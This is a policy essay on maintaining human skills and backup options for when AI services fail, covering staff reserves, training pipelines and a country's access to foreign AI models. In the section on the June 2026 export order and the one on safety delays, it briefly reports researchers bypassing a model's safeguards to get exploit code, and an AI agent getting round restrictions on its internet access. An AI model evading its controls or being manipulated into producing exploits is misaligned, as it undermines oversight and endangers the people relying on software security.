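A telephone line staffed for a few difficult cases cannot immediately handle everyone else's inquiries too. Suppose the benefits office receives 2,000 inquiries a week. A chatbot answers 1,900 and staff answer 100 by phone, though they have time for 150. If the chatbot fails, the staff can answer only 7.5% of the inquiries, and the caseworkers who might help them are already deciding claims by hand. The line is still worth having because its number works, claimants know it, and its staff know what people ask. The manager can therefore add temporary helpers faster than she could set up a new service. She would also need a recorded message telling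 people with non-urgent questions to call back the next week.

Several laws give people a right to reach a human. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally lets people subject to an important, fully automated decision ask for a person to intervene. EU rules that took effect in June 2026 give customers buying financial services online a right to human help when the seller uses a chatbot, before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Spain has gone further by limiting waiting times. From the end of 2026, large companies there must answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average and let customers speak to a person.

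These rights protect customers from being stuck with a machine, but they help less when a society loses the use of an AI system. The person who answers might only read out what the system decided. To be a useful fallback, that person needs the authority to change the decision and enough skill to make it without the system. None of these laws requires a test of that skill.

The most serious objection to such channels is that they can become a second-class service for the poor. A claimant who can't use the chatbot may wait 40 minutes on the phone while others get an answer in seconds, and politicians may cite the phone line as a reason not to make the chatbot easier to use. An office can reduce the risk by charging the same for both channels, publishing the waiting times for each and rotating all its staff through the counter, which also gives more of them practice with unusual cases. These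 measures won't make the two channels equally fast, so it is still worth paying to teach people who want to learn how to use the digital service.

### When diversity costs more than it protects

A regulator could order organisations that share a supplier to use different ones. The ten hospitals could split into groups of four, three and three, each with its own AI provider. Each provider would still fail on seven days a year, so each hospital would lose its AI as often as before. But as long as only one provider failed at a time, no more than four hospitals would need help with urgent scans, and eight radiologists would be enough.

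Suppose using three products instead of one costs each of the ten hospitals €60,000 a year, or €600,000 in total, because they lose their joint discount and have more products to test. The authority could instead close the same gap in urgent cover for €120,000 by paying eight more radiologists from outside the group €15,000 a year each to be available at short notice. Using three products would then be poor value, unless the hospitals also need to prepare for losing a product for longer than the outside radiologists can stay.

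It may also make the ordinary service worse. If the third provider's software leads radiologists to miss one more finding in every 1,000 scans, and three hospitals each read 100,000 scans a year with it, they will miss 300 more findings every year, even in years without a serious outage. A small provider may also be less secure than a large one. If it rents its computers from the same cloud as its competitors, the hospitals would be paying for separate providers but could still all be hit by the same cloud failure.

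Diversity is most useful where people can't take over the work and the harm grows faster than the number of organisations affected. If one bank can't process payments for a day, its customers can borrow money or use another account, but if no bank can, wages go unpaid and shops can't restock. DORA requires a financial firm to consider the risk of concentration before it signs a contract for a critical function, but even then lets the firm choose whether to use more than one supplier.

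## Training newcomers and holding a reserve of skilled people

The caseworkers who practise for half a day a week and the radiologists on call learned their work before AI did most of it, and they will eventually retire. If a profession has equal numbers at every stage of a 35-year career and nobody joins, it loses 29% of its members in ten years and 57% in twenty, however well they keep in practice.

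Replacing skilled people may be difficult, because beginners used to learn on simple cases that AI can now handle. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that people in many fields build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, so juniors who never do those tasks may not develop the judgement to oversee the AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this the "Missing Junior Loop" and warns that a generation unable to check AI's work would have to use AI to check it. Economists disagree about how far this has gone.

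### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The most cited evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees at US firms that use the payroll company ADP. It divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

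Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. That is bad for the supply of future experts, because people who are never hired miss even the experience that a dismissed junior has gained.

The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and grew among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Employers may therefore be offering fewer junior jobs while wanting more of the knowledge that people gain in them.

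SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar negative effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. Critics propose other causes. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), but the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. David Deming, a Harvard economist, suspects remote work. He says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, which makes sense if beginners are harder to teach from a distance. It also found that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. The Stanford gap remains after controlling for remote work, although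 the Stanford researchers accept that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT.

Figures for graduates as a whole don't show a clear AI effect either. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees have jobs much less exposed to AI. According to Employ America, recent graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years before companies widely adopted AI.

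Unemployment is a poor measure of whether a profession is training enough people, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed while not learning to program.

The payroll study also has weaknesses. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that this difference is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, sectors where a country would badly need a fallback. The researchers describe the results as patterns, not proof that AI caused them. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

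A profession that hires fewer beginners now will have fewer experts in ten years, whatever the cause, but the best remedy depends on the cause. If hiring fell because of remote work, seating juniors beside experienced colleagues would do more good than restricting AI.

AI may also help beginners become competent sooner. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi describe a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, in which those with two months' experience and an AI assistant did about as well as those with more than six months and no assistant. Some of this was real learning, because agents who had used the assistant worked faster during outages, when it made no suggestions, than they had before they got it. But customer support is a favourable case, because agents answer similar questions hundreds of times, while a caseworker may see a rare exception only twice a year. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi suggest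 giving less experienced workers occasional tasks without AI, to find out whether it is speeding up their learning or hiding a lack of skill.

### Keeping beginners learning

Testing people without AI is the cheapest remedy and reaches almost everyone. In England, pupils take one of their three GCSE mathematics papers, usually at 16, without a calculator. Professional bodies can do something similar. In March 2026, ACCA, an international accountancy body, stopped letting most candidates sit its exams at home because of cheating with AI.

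Such exams give schools and students a reason to practise unaided. This matters because the trials of learning with AI found that people who simply ask it for answers often learn less. But an exam taken at 22 doesn't show what someone can do at 40. It also mostly tests textbook knowledge, so a trainee accountant could pass without ever having noticed that a client's explanation didn't fit the accounts.

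People learn that kind of judgement on real cases. US surgical trainees must complete at least 850 major operations under supervision before they qualify in general surgery. A radiology programme could require each trainee to read 1,000 scans before seeing the software's marks, with an experienced radiologist reviewing the results. It would have to specify the difficult cases as well as the total. When keyhole surgery became the usual way to remove a gallbladder, trainees did far fewer open operations. The few that remain are often the hardest, because surgeons still have to open the patient up when a keyhole operation goes wrong.

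*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes software that tracks what each junior can do and assigns slightly harder tasks, even if AI could do them faster. It presents this as better than having juniors watch AI agents work. The benefits office could try a simple version by giving a new caseworker single-person claims in the first month, family claims in the third and disputed tenancies in the sixth. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a system produces better experts, and it requires an employer willing to hire juniors.

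Many employers have a good reason not to train newcomers. Suppose it costs a town €40,000 to train a caseworker to decide claims without AI, and half of those it trains soon leave for other towns. The town then pays €80,000 for each one who stays, and its neighbours get the others for nothing. If every town waits for another to do the training, there will be no trained caseworkers to hire.

A subsidy can correct this. In the US, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, has long paid hospitals part of the cost of training doctors. But a scheme can miss beginners, as the UK's experience shows. Since 2017 large employers there have paid 0.5% of their wage bill into an apprenticeship fund, which they can spend on training. The number of new apprentices fell after the change, and employers used much of the money to train older staff they already had. A subsidy meant to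 build a fallback should therefore pay only for newcomers, and should require them to do a set number of cases without AI so that it doesn't fund juniors who only approve AI output.

Simulators have the best experimental results. In a trial published in 2014, the US National Council of State Boards of Nursing randomly assigned students on ten nursing programmes to replace up to half of their clinical hours with simulation. Those who replaced half did about as well in the licensing exam as those who trained mostly with patients, and managers rated the two groups about equally during their first six months at work. Many US states now let nursing schools replace up to half of clinical hours with simulation.

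Even those students spent half their clinical hours with real patients, so the trial does not show that simulation alone is enough. Gan and Gan point out that people can sometimes keep a skill without doing every task they learned it from, but that someone has to check, task by task, whether the exercises cover the range of real cases. Simulators are most useful for events too rare or dangerous to practise otherwise. For ordinary judgement, a subsidised post in which trainees handle cases under supervision and without AI is probably better, though it costs much more.

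### A reserve for society as a whole

These remedies supply newcomers to professions that still employ people. In some professions, AI may do so much of the work that employers keep too few people to run the service without it. A society could then pay for a human reserve, people who have been tested on doing the work without AI and are available when AI is lost.

*Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve. It defines strategic resilience as a society's ability to keep power over critical systems relative to advanced AI, which involves more than coping with outages. The paper describes two trends that threaten this ability. People lose skills that they hand to AI, and AI develops abilities that no human has, which the paper calls supersession.

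The threat determines what kind of reserve is useful. If one provider has an outage, people can work with another provider's AI. If a society has stopped trusting AI systems in general, its reservists need tools that contain no AI, and they may have to investigate or shut down a system that is still running. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) gives a cybersecurity example: people who have lost their skills may be unable to step in when an attacker manipulates the AI.

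The position paper presents the reserve as a direction for research and names three problems for further study: modelling the threats, measuring skills and developing policy. Methods that organisations already use offer a start on the first two. A government could choose which functions the reserve covers by the criteria that the benefits manager used: harm, tolerable outage, substitutes and retraining time. It could measure skill by testing reservists each year on cases with known answers and by having whole teams run a service without AI.

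It is harder to model public policy on what an office does, because someone has to decide who pays, whether the state may compel people to serve, and who can call them up. A private hospital that has dismissed its radiologists would gladly rely on a public reserve, so the state should charge for the help or require the hospital to keep some radiologists of its own. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes a similar "strategic human capital reserve" of experts who practise on publicly funded simulators, in fields such as cybersecurity, emergency response and infrastructure. No country appears to run a reserve designed for the loss of AI, but navies and armies have long maintained skills and kept people in reserve for emergencies.

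### Sextants, soldiers and Finnish stockpiles

Naval officers used to work out a ship's position by measuring the angles of stars with a sextant. The US Naval Academy dropped the subject once satellite navigation had become standard, then began teaching it again in 2015 because an enemy could jam or attack the satellite signal. Some officers who had learned the skill were still serving, and the academy that trains US merchant navy officers had never stopped teaching it, so the Navy did not have to relearn it from books, as it would have after a forty-year gap.

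The revived course began with only a few hours of teaching, enough to introduce the method but not to make anyone good at it. A skilled navigator with a sextant can find a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a narrow harbour in fog. Satellite positioning is accurate to within a few metres.

Military reserves maintain skills and keep the people who have them available. Members of the US Army Reserve typically train for one weekend a month and two weeks a year, nearly 40 days in all. The Army can also recall former soldiers from its Individual Ready Reserve, who generally don't train regularly. These soldiers cost far less but need more retraining before they are useful. A civilian reserve that was only a list of retired experts would have the same weakness.

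Finland prepares its whole economy for emergencies. It stockpiles goods such as grain, fuel and medicines, partly funded by a levy on energy, and companies in critical sectors plan with the authorities. It has about 900,000 military reservists for a wartime force of about 280,000, so it can choose those with suitable and recent training. Employers can ask the armed forces not to call up staff who are essential to a critical service, which prevents a power company and the army from both counting on the same engineer. A reserve of skilled people against the loss of AI would need a similar rule.

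### How many people a reserve needs

Suppose a country needs 200 controllers to run its power grid without AI. Training takes three years, and 10% of the controllers leave each year. (These numbers are invented.) The country needs 200 ÷ 0.9², or about 247, controllers when it loses the AI, according to Gan and Gan's formula for starting stock. It would have 222 after a year and 200 after two years, just before the first new recruits finish their training.

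An interruption of a few weeks would require only 200 controllers. The country needs the other 47 if it has to do without AI for years and nobody is already in training. If 20 trainees finished each year throughout the emergency, they would replace the 20 controllers who left, and 200 would be enough. But the instructors are probably controllers themselves. If they all have to work shifts when the AI fails, training stops and the country needs all 247.

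The result also depends on how many reservists keep their skill.

| What happens each year | Share still able to serve | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% leave | 95% | 222 |
| 10% leave | 90% | 247 |
| 10% leave, and 5% of the others fail their skills test | 85.5% | 274 |
| 10% leave, and 30% of the others fail | 63% | 504 |

If people's skills fade this quickly, the reserve has to be twice as large, so regular practice could be cheaper than recruiting more people. Some reservists will also be ill, abroad or unwilling to come. If only 80% turn up, the country needs 309 people on the list to get 247.

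### Paying reservists and keeping them skilled

A part-time reserve costs much less than a full-time one. If each controller trains for 20 days a year at €400 a day and gets €2,000 for passing the annual test, 247 of them cost about €2.5 million a year. Employing them full time at €80,000 each would cost about €20 million. The British armed forces use a similar incentive, paying reservists a tax-free annual bonus only if they complete their training and meet set standards. US law generally requires employers to give reservists their jobs back after military service. Without such protection, controllers who had moved to other careers would risk losing their new jobs if they returned to duty when called up.

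Spending more to keep people can save money overall. At a 10% loss rate the country has to train about 25 new controllers a year, and at 5% only 11. If each costs €100,000 to train, halving the loss rate saves about €1.4 million a year, plus €250,000 because the reserve can have 25 fewer people. A further bonus of up to about €7,000 a year for each reservist would pay for itself if it halved the loss rate.

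Even paid reservists could lose their skill without real work. An army doctor who works in a civilian hospital treats patients all year, but a reservist tank gunner has no civilian job that involves firing a tank's gun. Grid controllers would be more like the gunner once AI ran every control room. The 20 days of training might preserve some of their skill, but nobody has measured how much.

The problem also gets worse with time. The first reservists would have years of experience running the grid and could tell when a simulated fault was unrealistic. Their successors would have learned from simulators, and eventually from instructors who had never run the grid. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators in the 1980s.

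The best response is to give the reserve real work. Suppose running the grid by hand takes 40 controllers on each of three daily shifts. If the operator did this one day a month, with the AI ready to take over, it would have 120 places to fill, so each of the 247 reservists would work a real shift about once every two months. The grid might use more fuel on those days. Where manual work would be too dangerous even with the AI standing by, the reserve should recruit people whose jobs use the same knowledge, such as accident investigators and the engineers who test the AI. If there are too few of them and a simulator can't reproduce the work, the country may not be able to keep a useful reserve.

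### When there is no old skill to keep

Training and practice cannot preserve a skill that no human ever had. In 2018 Google researchers described software that could tell whether a photograph of the back of an eye came from a man or a woman, which eye doctors had been unable to do. If a hospital came to rely on software to find an early sign of disease that doctors likewise couldn't see, it couldn't prepare for an outage by keeping its doctors in practice or holding more of them in reserve, because without the software they would do no better than chance.

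An older method may still achieve the same purpose. The hospital could go back to blood tests, which might find the disease later but would still find it. Biologists can use AI to predict a protein's shape in minutes, which nobody could do reliably by hand, but laboratories can also determine the shape by experiment, often over months. So the skill to keep is running the blood test or the experiment. While the AI is working, people can also use these methods to check a sample of its results.

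Going back to human control is harder when AI made a new service possible. A future grid might rely on AI to coordinate millions of home batteries every second. No human controller has ever done that, so going back would mean running a simpler grid, with larger reserves of conventional power and perhaps planned cuts for some customers. Engineers would have to design and build that option before the AI failed. If the older power stations had closed, 247 skilled controllers could not maintain the power supply.

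Supersession can also happen gradually, as people come to expect more. A radiologist who finds as many cancers in 2040 as in 2020 has lost no skill, but patients may by then find that unacceptable. A government should therefore decide in advance what lower standard it would accept in an emergency, and test its reservists against it. If nobody could perform a function even to that standard, the government has to keep an older method working, find a technical backup that would not fail with the main system, or limit how much people depend on the AI.

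## Securing a country's access to AI

A country that loses the use of AI can fall back on skilled people and older methods it has kept in reserve. Its government can also try to prevent the loss, but this is harder when the supplier is abroad. In June 2026 the US government switched off two AI models around the world with a single order.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, mainly to find and fix weaknesses in software.

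Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order. The order required it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the US, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Customers who used the models through a data centre in their own country lost access too. Amazon's cloud business withdrew the models in every region at Anthropic's request, according to The Indian Express.

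This was the first known export control on a particular AI model, according to National Law Review. Earlier US controls had mostly covered chips and other hardware.

US officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to find weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government feared that hostile users could do the same, as Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic objected that the letter did not explain the concern in detail and that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government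 has not published its evidence.

On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models for testing. It also added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often, so customers who had tested Fable 5 in June had to test it again in July.

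### What users and other governments did

Most users could switch to other models. Anthropic's other models remained available, and AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that those models, along with GPT-5.5 and open-weight models, could do nearly everything European customers needed, except some cyberdefence work. The two models had also been out for only three days, so hardly anyone had come to depend on them. An order against every model of a large provider, or against one that hospitals had used for years, would do far more harm.

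Security teams probably lost the most. European organisations in Anthropic's programme for protecting software, including NATO, lost access without notice, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article lists the EU's cybersecurity agency among these organisations, but elsewhere describes the agency as still negotiating access.

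The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", even though the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

According to The Decoder, EU officials negotiated with the White House, and a European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that French President Macron warned that "we" would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access.

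S. Krishnan, a senior Indian official, said US officials had mentioned that they would not cut off access to technology after providing it. "I think that was an assurance," he added, according to South Asian Herald (2026). The two governments are also working on a framework for releasing advanced models, according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI*. Until they sign an agreement, India is relying on Krishnan's account of a conversation.

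A second American supplier might not have helped anyone who needed the newest models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

### Disputes with a supplier and delays for safety

A government can also lose a supplier by falling out with it. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February 2026 to drop these limits, and it refused. On 3 March he declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's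 products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could influence how it behaved, and did not require malicious intent.

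Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the designation stands. Defence contractors have to stop using Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

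The department did not stop using Claude straight away. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the US military used it in operations against Iran after the talks had collapsed. On 20 November a senior official said that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses. The department is one of the world's richest customers and gave itself half a year to replace the supplier, so a smaller state should not plan on doing it in a month.

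Developers also hold models back for safety reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its users' limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). That month OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive said it might wait longer if the safety work was not good enough by January, according to *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, a report by the Ukrainian news site Fraza that cites Reuters.

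None of these decisions took away a model that the public was already using, but they matter to a government that has planned around a model it doesn't have yet. If a tax authority cuts its staff in the autumn because it expects a better model in January, a six-week delay leaves it with too few staff and no new model. It should wait to cut staff until the model is running and has passed its tests. A developer could also find a serious fault in a model already on sale and rightly withdraw it, and customers would then need a fallback.

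### What a country would have to control

AI services depend on chips, data centres, models, applications and the staff who run them. A country that controls one of these can still lose the service if it loses access to another. On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for Maven, a battlefield analysis system from the American company Palantir. The defence minister said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces and that Poland would hold "all the keys". But Palantir still writes the software, and Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* asks what Poland would do if it wanted to leave in the third year. The minister answered that no European company could offer the same capabilities, which may well be true.

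Chips are the hardest part to replace. American companies design most of the advanced ones, and making them requires factories and equipment in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so no country can produce them alone. However, chips a country has already installed keep working under an embargo, usually for years, so a domestic data centre gives it time even if it can't buy the next generation of chips. The German economist Clemens Fuest, quoted by DW, says Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, the US 75% and China 15%.

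The table compares a state's main options. The costs and times are rough judgements for a medium-sized country.

| Option | Cost | Time | Protects against | Leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic frontier model | Tens of billions of euros, and more for each new generation | Five years or more, with no certainty of catching up | Foreign orders and withdrawals that affect models | Supply of chips; failure of the domestic developer |
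| Domestic computing power | Hundreds of millions to billions | Two to five years | Loss of foreign data centres | Supply of new chips; loss of a foreign model that runs there |
| Stored open-weight models | A few million, plus the machines to run them | Months | Withdrawal of a model by its developer or a government | Ageing; hidden faults; too few machines |
| Several foreign suppliers | A second contract and regular tests | Months | Failure of one company; an order, if the suppliers are in different countries | Clouds and chips that the suppliers share |
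| Agreements with allies | Little money, but concessions elsewhere | A year or more | Sudden or discriminatory limits | An ally that puts its own security first |
| Contract guarantees | A higher price | Months | Short notice, price rises, early retirement of a model | Government orders; bankruptcy |

### What governments are building

Most countries cannot afford to build their own frontier model. AI Frontiers reports that Meta will spend $125 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, yet its models are still behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

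In 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI. That is less than a fifth of what Meta spends in a year, and AI Frontiers reports that the EU has since scaled the plans down. The Commission proposed a broader package on technological sovereignty ten days before the June order, according to DigiconAsia. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says the package is meant to reduce dependence on the US.

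The UK has concentrated on computing power. In 2025 the government set out to increase its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and set aside up to £500 million for a unit that supports British AI companies. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has over 5,000 Nvidia chips. Scientists use it for research, so the government would need an agreement to interrupt their work before it could run public services on the machine in an emergency.

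In 2024, India approved a five-year programme of about ₹104 billion (roughly $1.25 billion). Much of the money subsidises computing power, and the government has chosen 12 companies to build Indian models, according to Outlook Business. The June order led to calls for a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Even that fund would equal about 4% of Meta's spending.

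Switzerland took a cheaper approach. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre trained a model called Apertus and released it in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. Apertus was well behind the best models, and the Swiss still needed American chips to train it, but other countries can download it and check how it was built.

Nigeria, a lower-middle-income country, spent even less by starting from an existing model. N-ATLAS, released the same month, adapts a small open-weight model from Meta to Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian English. Nigeria can continue using its copy whatever Meta does, but it will need a new base model to keep up with advances in AI.

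Poorer countries often have AI because someone else pays for it. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The clinics may gain a great deal, but the donors could change their priorities as easily as a foreign government could order access cut off. Rwanda's health ministry therefore has good reason to ask at the start who will pay in 2029 and what the clinics will do if nobody does.

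### Storing open-weight models

A government could archive several open-weight models, because downloaded copies keep working whatever the developers do. Storing them would cost almost nothing, since a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter and fits on a portable disk.

Running the model costs more than storing it, because the entire model has to fit in the chips' memory. At 141 gigabytes per chip, one copy needs at least eight chips. If an eight-chip machine can serve 500 officials at a time and 30,000 officials need it, the country needs 60 machines, or 480 chips, roughly a tenth of the number in Isambard-AI. A government that stored the models but reserved no machines would have to buy chips during the emergency, when other countries would be trying to buy them too.

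The archive also needs the software that runs the models, licences that allow government use, tests for each public service, and engineers who have started the whole system at least once. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, shows whether anyone has altered the copy since the government stored it, but not whether the original developer built in a hidden fault. Some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which worries many Western governments. A model on machines with no outside connection can't send data abroad, but it could still give bad advice on certain subjects.

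A government that relies on open models has to replace them regularly as they age, so it needs developers to keep publishing new ones. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warns of a trend against open models, driven partly by fears that powerful ones could be misused. A government could pay for open models itself, as Switzerland did.

### Promises from allies and suppliers

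A contract alone can't guarantee access to AI, because the supplier has to obey its own government. On 12 June Anthropic could only comply with its government's order and apologise. TechRadar's opinion article *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* also argues that a contract isn't enough. Its writer works for a company that sells support for older software, so he gains if customers worry about their vendors, but the June order supports his argument.

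Contracts are still useful against ordinary commercial risks. A ministry can ask for notice before a model is retired, a limit on price rises, and the right to keep running an approved older version for a time. It can also ask the supplier to deposit the model with a third party, who would hand it over if the company went bankrupt. Few developers of leading models are likely to agree to this, and an export control could forbid the handover anyway.

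An agreement between governments directly addresses orders to cut off access. A useful one would require consultation before a cut-off and let hospitals and emergency services keep using a model for, say, 90 days while they switched to another. It could also set out how a government proves who its users are, since Anthropic cut off all users partly because it couldn't check their nationality. An ally could still break the agreement in a crisis. But the US government didn't have to break any promise to the UK in June, and a written one would at least have given British officials a commitment to cite.

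### Autonomy or managed interdependence

The French council wants Europe to build up every part of the AI supply chain, including computing power, skilled engineers, advanced models and customers willing to buy European products. One argument is that a government can't negotiate well if it has nothing to fall back on. The plan would also prepare Europe for a long and complete cut-off, against which having several American suppliers would offer no protection.

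Others prefer managed interdependence, in which countries accept relying on each other and try to ensure that a cut-off would also hurt whoever orders it. AI Frontiers favours combining this with some European development of models and chips. It suggests that European countries, Japan, South Korea, India and Canada buy AI together, much as four European countries jointly developed the Eurofighter aircraft. The proposed buyers already provide parts of the chip industry, as well as customers and testing.

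The French council and AI Frontiers both want more data centres in Europe but differ over who should use them. The French council does not want the computing power to go only to American companies. AI Frontiers would welcome American developers, because a US government that cut Europe off would then hurt its own companies. Developers need the capacity. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month to rent some.

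The June order suggests that leverage may shorten a cut-off without preventing it. The US government went ahead although the order also harmed an American company, its foreign researchers and its American customers. On 19 June AI Frontiers predicted that the government would back down, because Anthropic could hardly develop models without its foreign staff, and the government did so 11 days later. This is only one case, and Anthropic's new safeguards may have influenced the decision more than the damage did. But if interdependence usually restores access after a few weeks, a country needs its own backup mainly for those weeks, and such a backup is much cheaper than a frontier model.

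Some people doubt that access to the newest models is worth fighting for. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe is better off without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because their safeguards are too weak. Her argument holds for office tasks, which older models can do, but is less convincing for cyberdefence, because attackers who get hold of such a model will use it whether or not Europe does.

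Full autonomy in AI costs too much to be a realistic aim for most countries. A government can get much of the same protection by listing the few services that must not be interrupted, keeping enough computers and stored models to keep them running, and buying the rest of its AI from suppliers in more than one country. The EU as a whole could reasonably try for more, as long as it doesn't neglect these cheap measures while it waits for a European frontier model.

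### When the supplier is domestic

A domestic supplier can create lock-in too. The Pentagon's dispute was with an American company, and American law didn't make Claude available on the terms the department wanted. A government that supports one national developer and requires every ministry to use it may end up with a supplier that can raise its prices or fall behind without losing a customer. France could face this with Mistral, which The Next Web calls the EU's only serious contender at the frontier.

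A national supplier may also stop being national. Germany's Aleph Alpha, once the country's main hope for its own language model, has merged with the Canadian company Cohere. The merger may strengthen both companies, but a German ministry that chose Aleph Alpha because it was German now has a partly foreign supplier.

The government can reduce the risk by treating the domestic company like any other supplier. It can pay for models on condition that the company publishes the weights, keep government data in a format that other products can read, and give part of the work to a second company. The government then has an alternative if the first company fails or refuses a request. These terms make the support less valuable to the domestic company, which will argue for exclusive contracts.

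### A health ministry's choice

Suppose a European health ministry uses an American company's model to sort 10,000 referral letters a day, so that specialists see urgent patients first. (All the numbers are invented.) About 500 of the letters are urgent, and the model misses 10 of those. Nurses could sort only 2,000 letters a day by hand, so without AI about 400 urgent letters a day would go unread.

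The ministry can afford one backup. A contract with a second American company, whose model is just as good, costs €0.4 million a year. An open-weight model on the ministry's own machines costs €2 million, mostly for hardware and engineers, and misses 30 urgent letters a day.

| | Second American supplier | Own weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost a year | €0.4 million | €2 million |
| First supplier is down for two days | 20 urgent letters missed | 60 missed |
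| US order stops both suppliers for 19 days | 7,600 unread | 570 missed |

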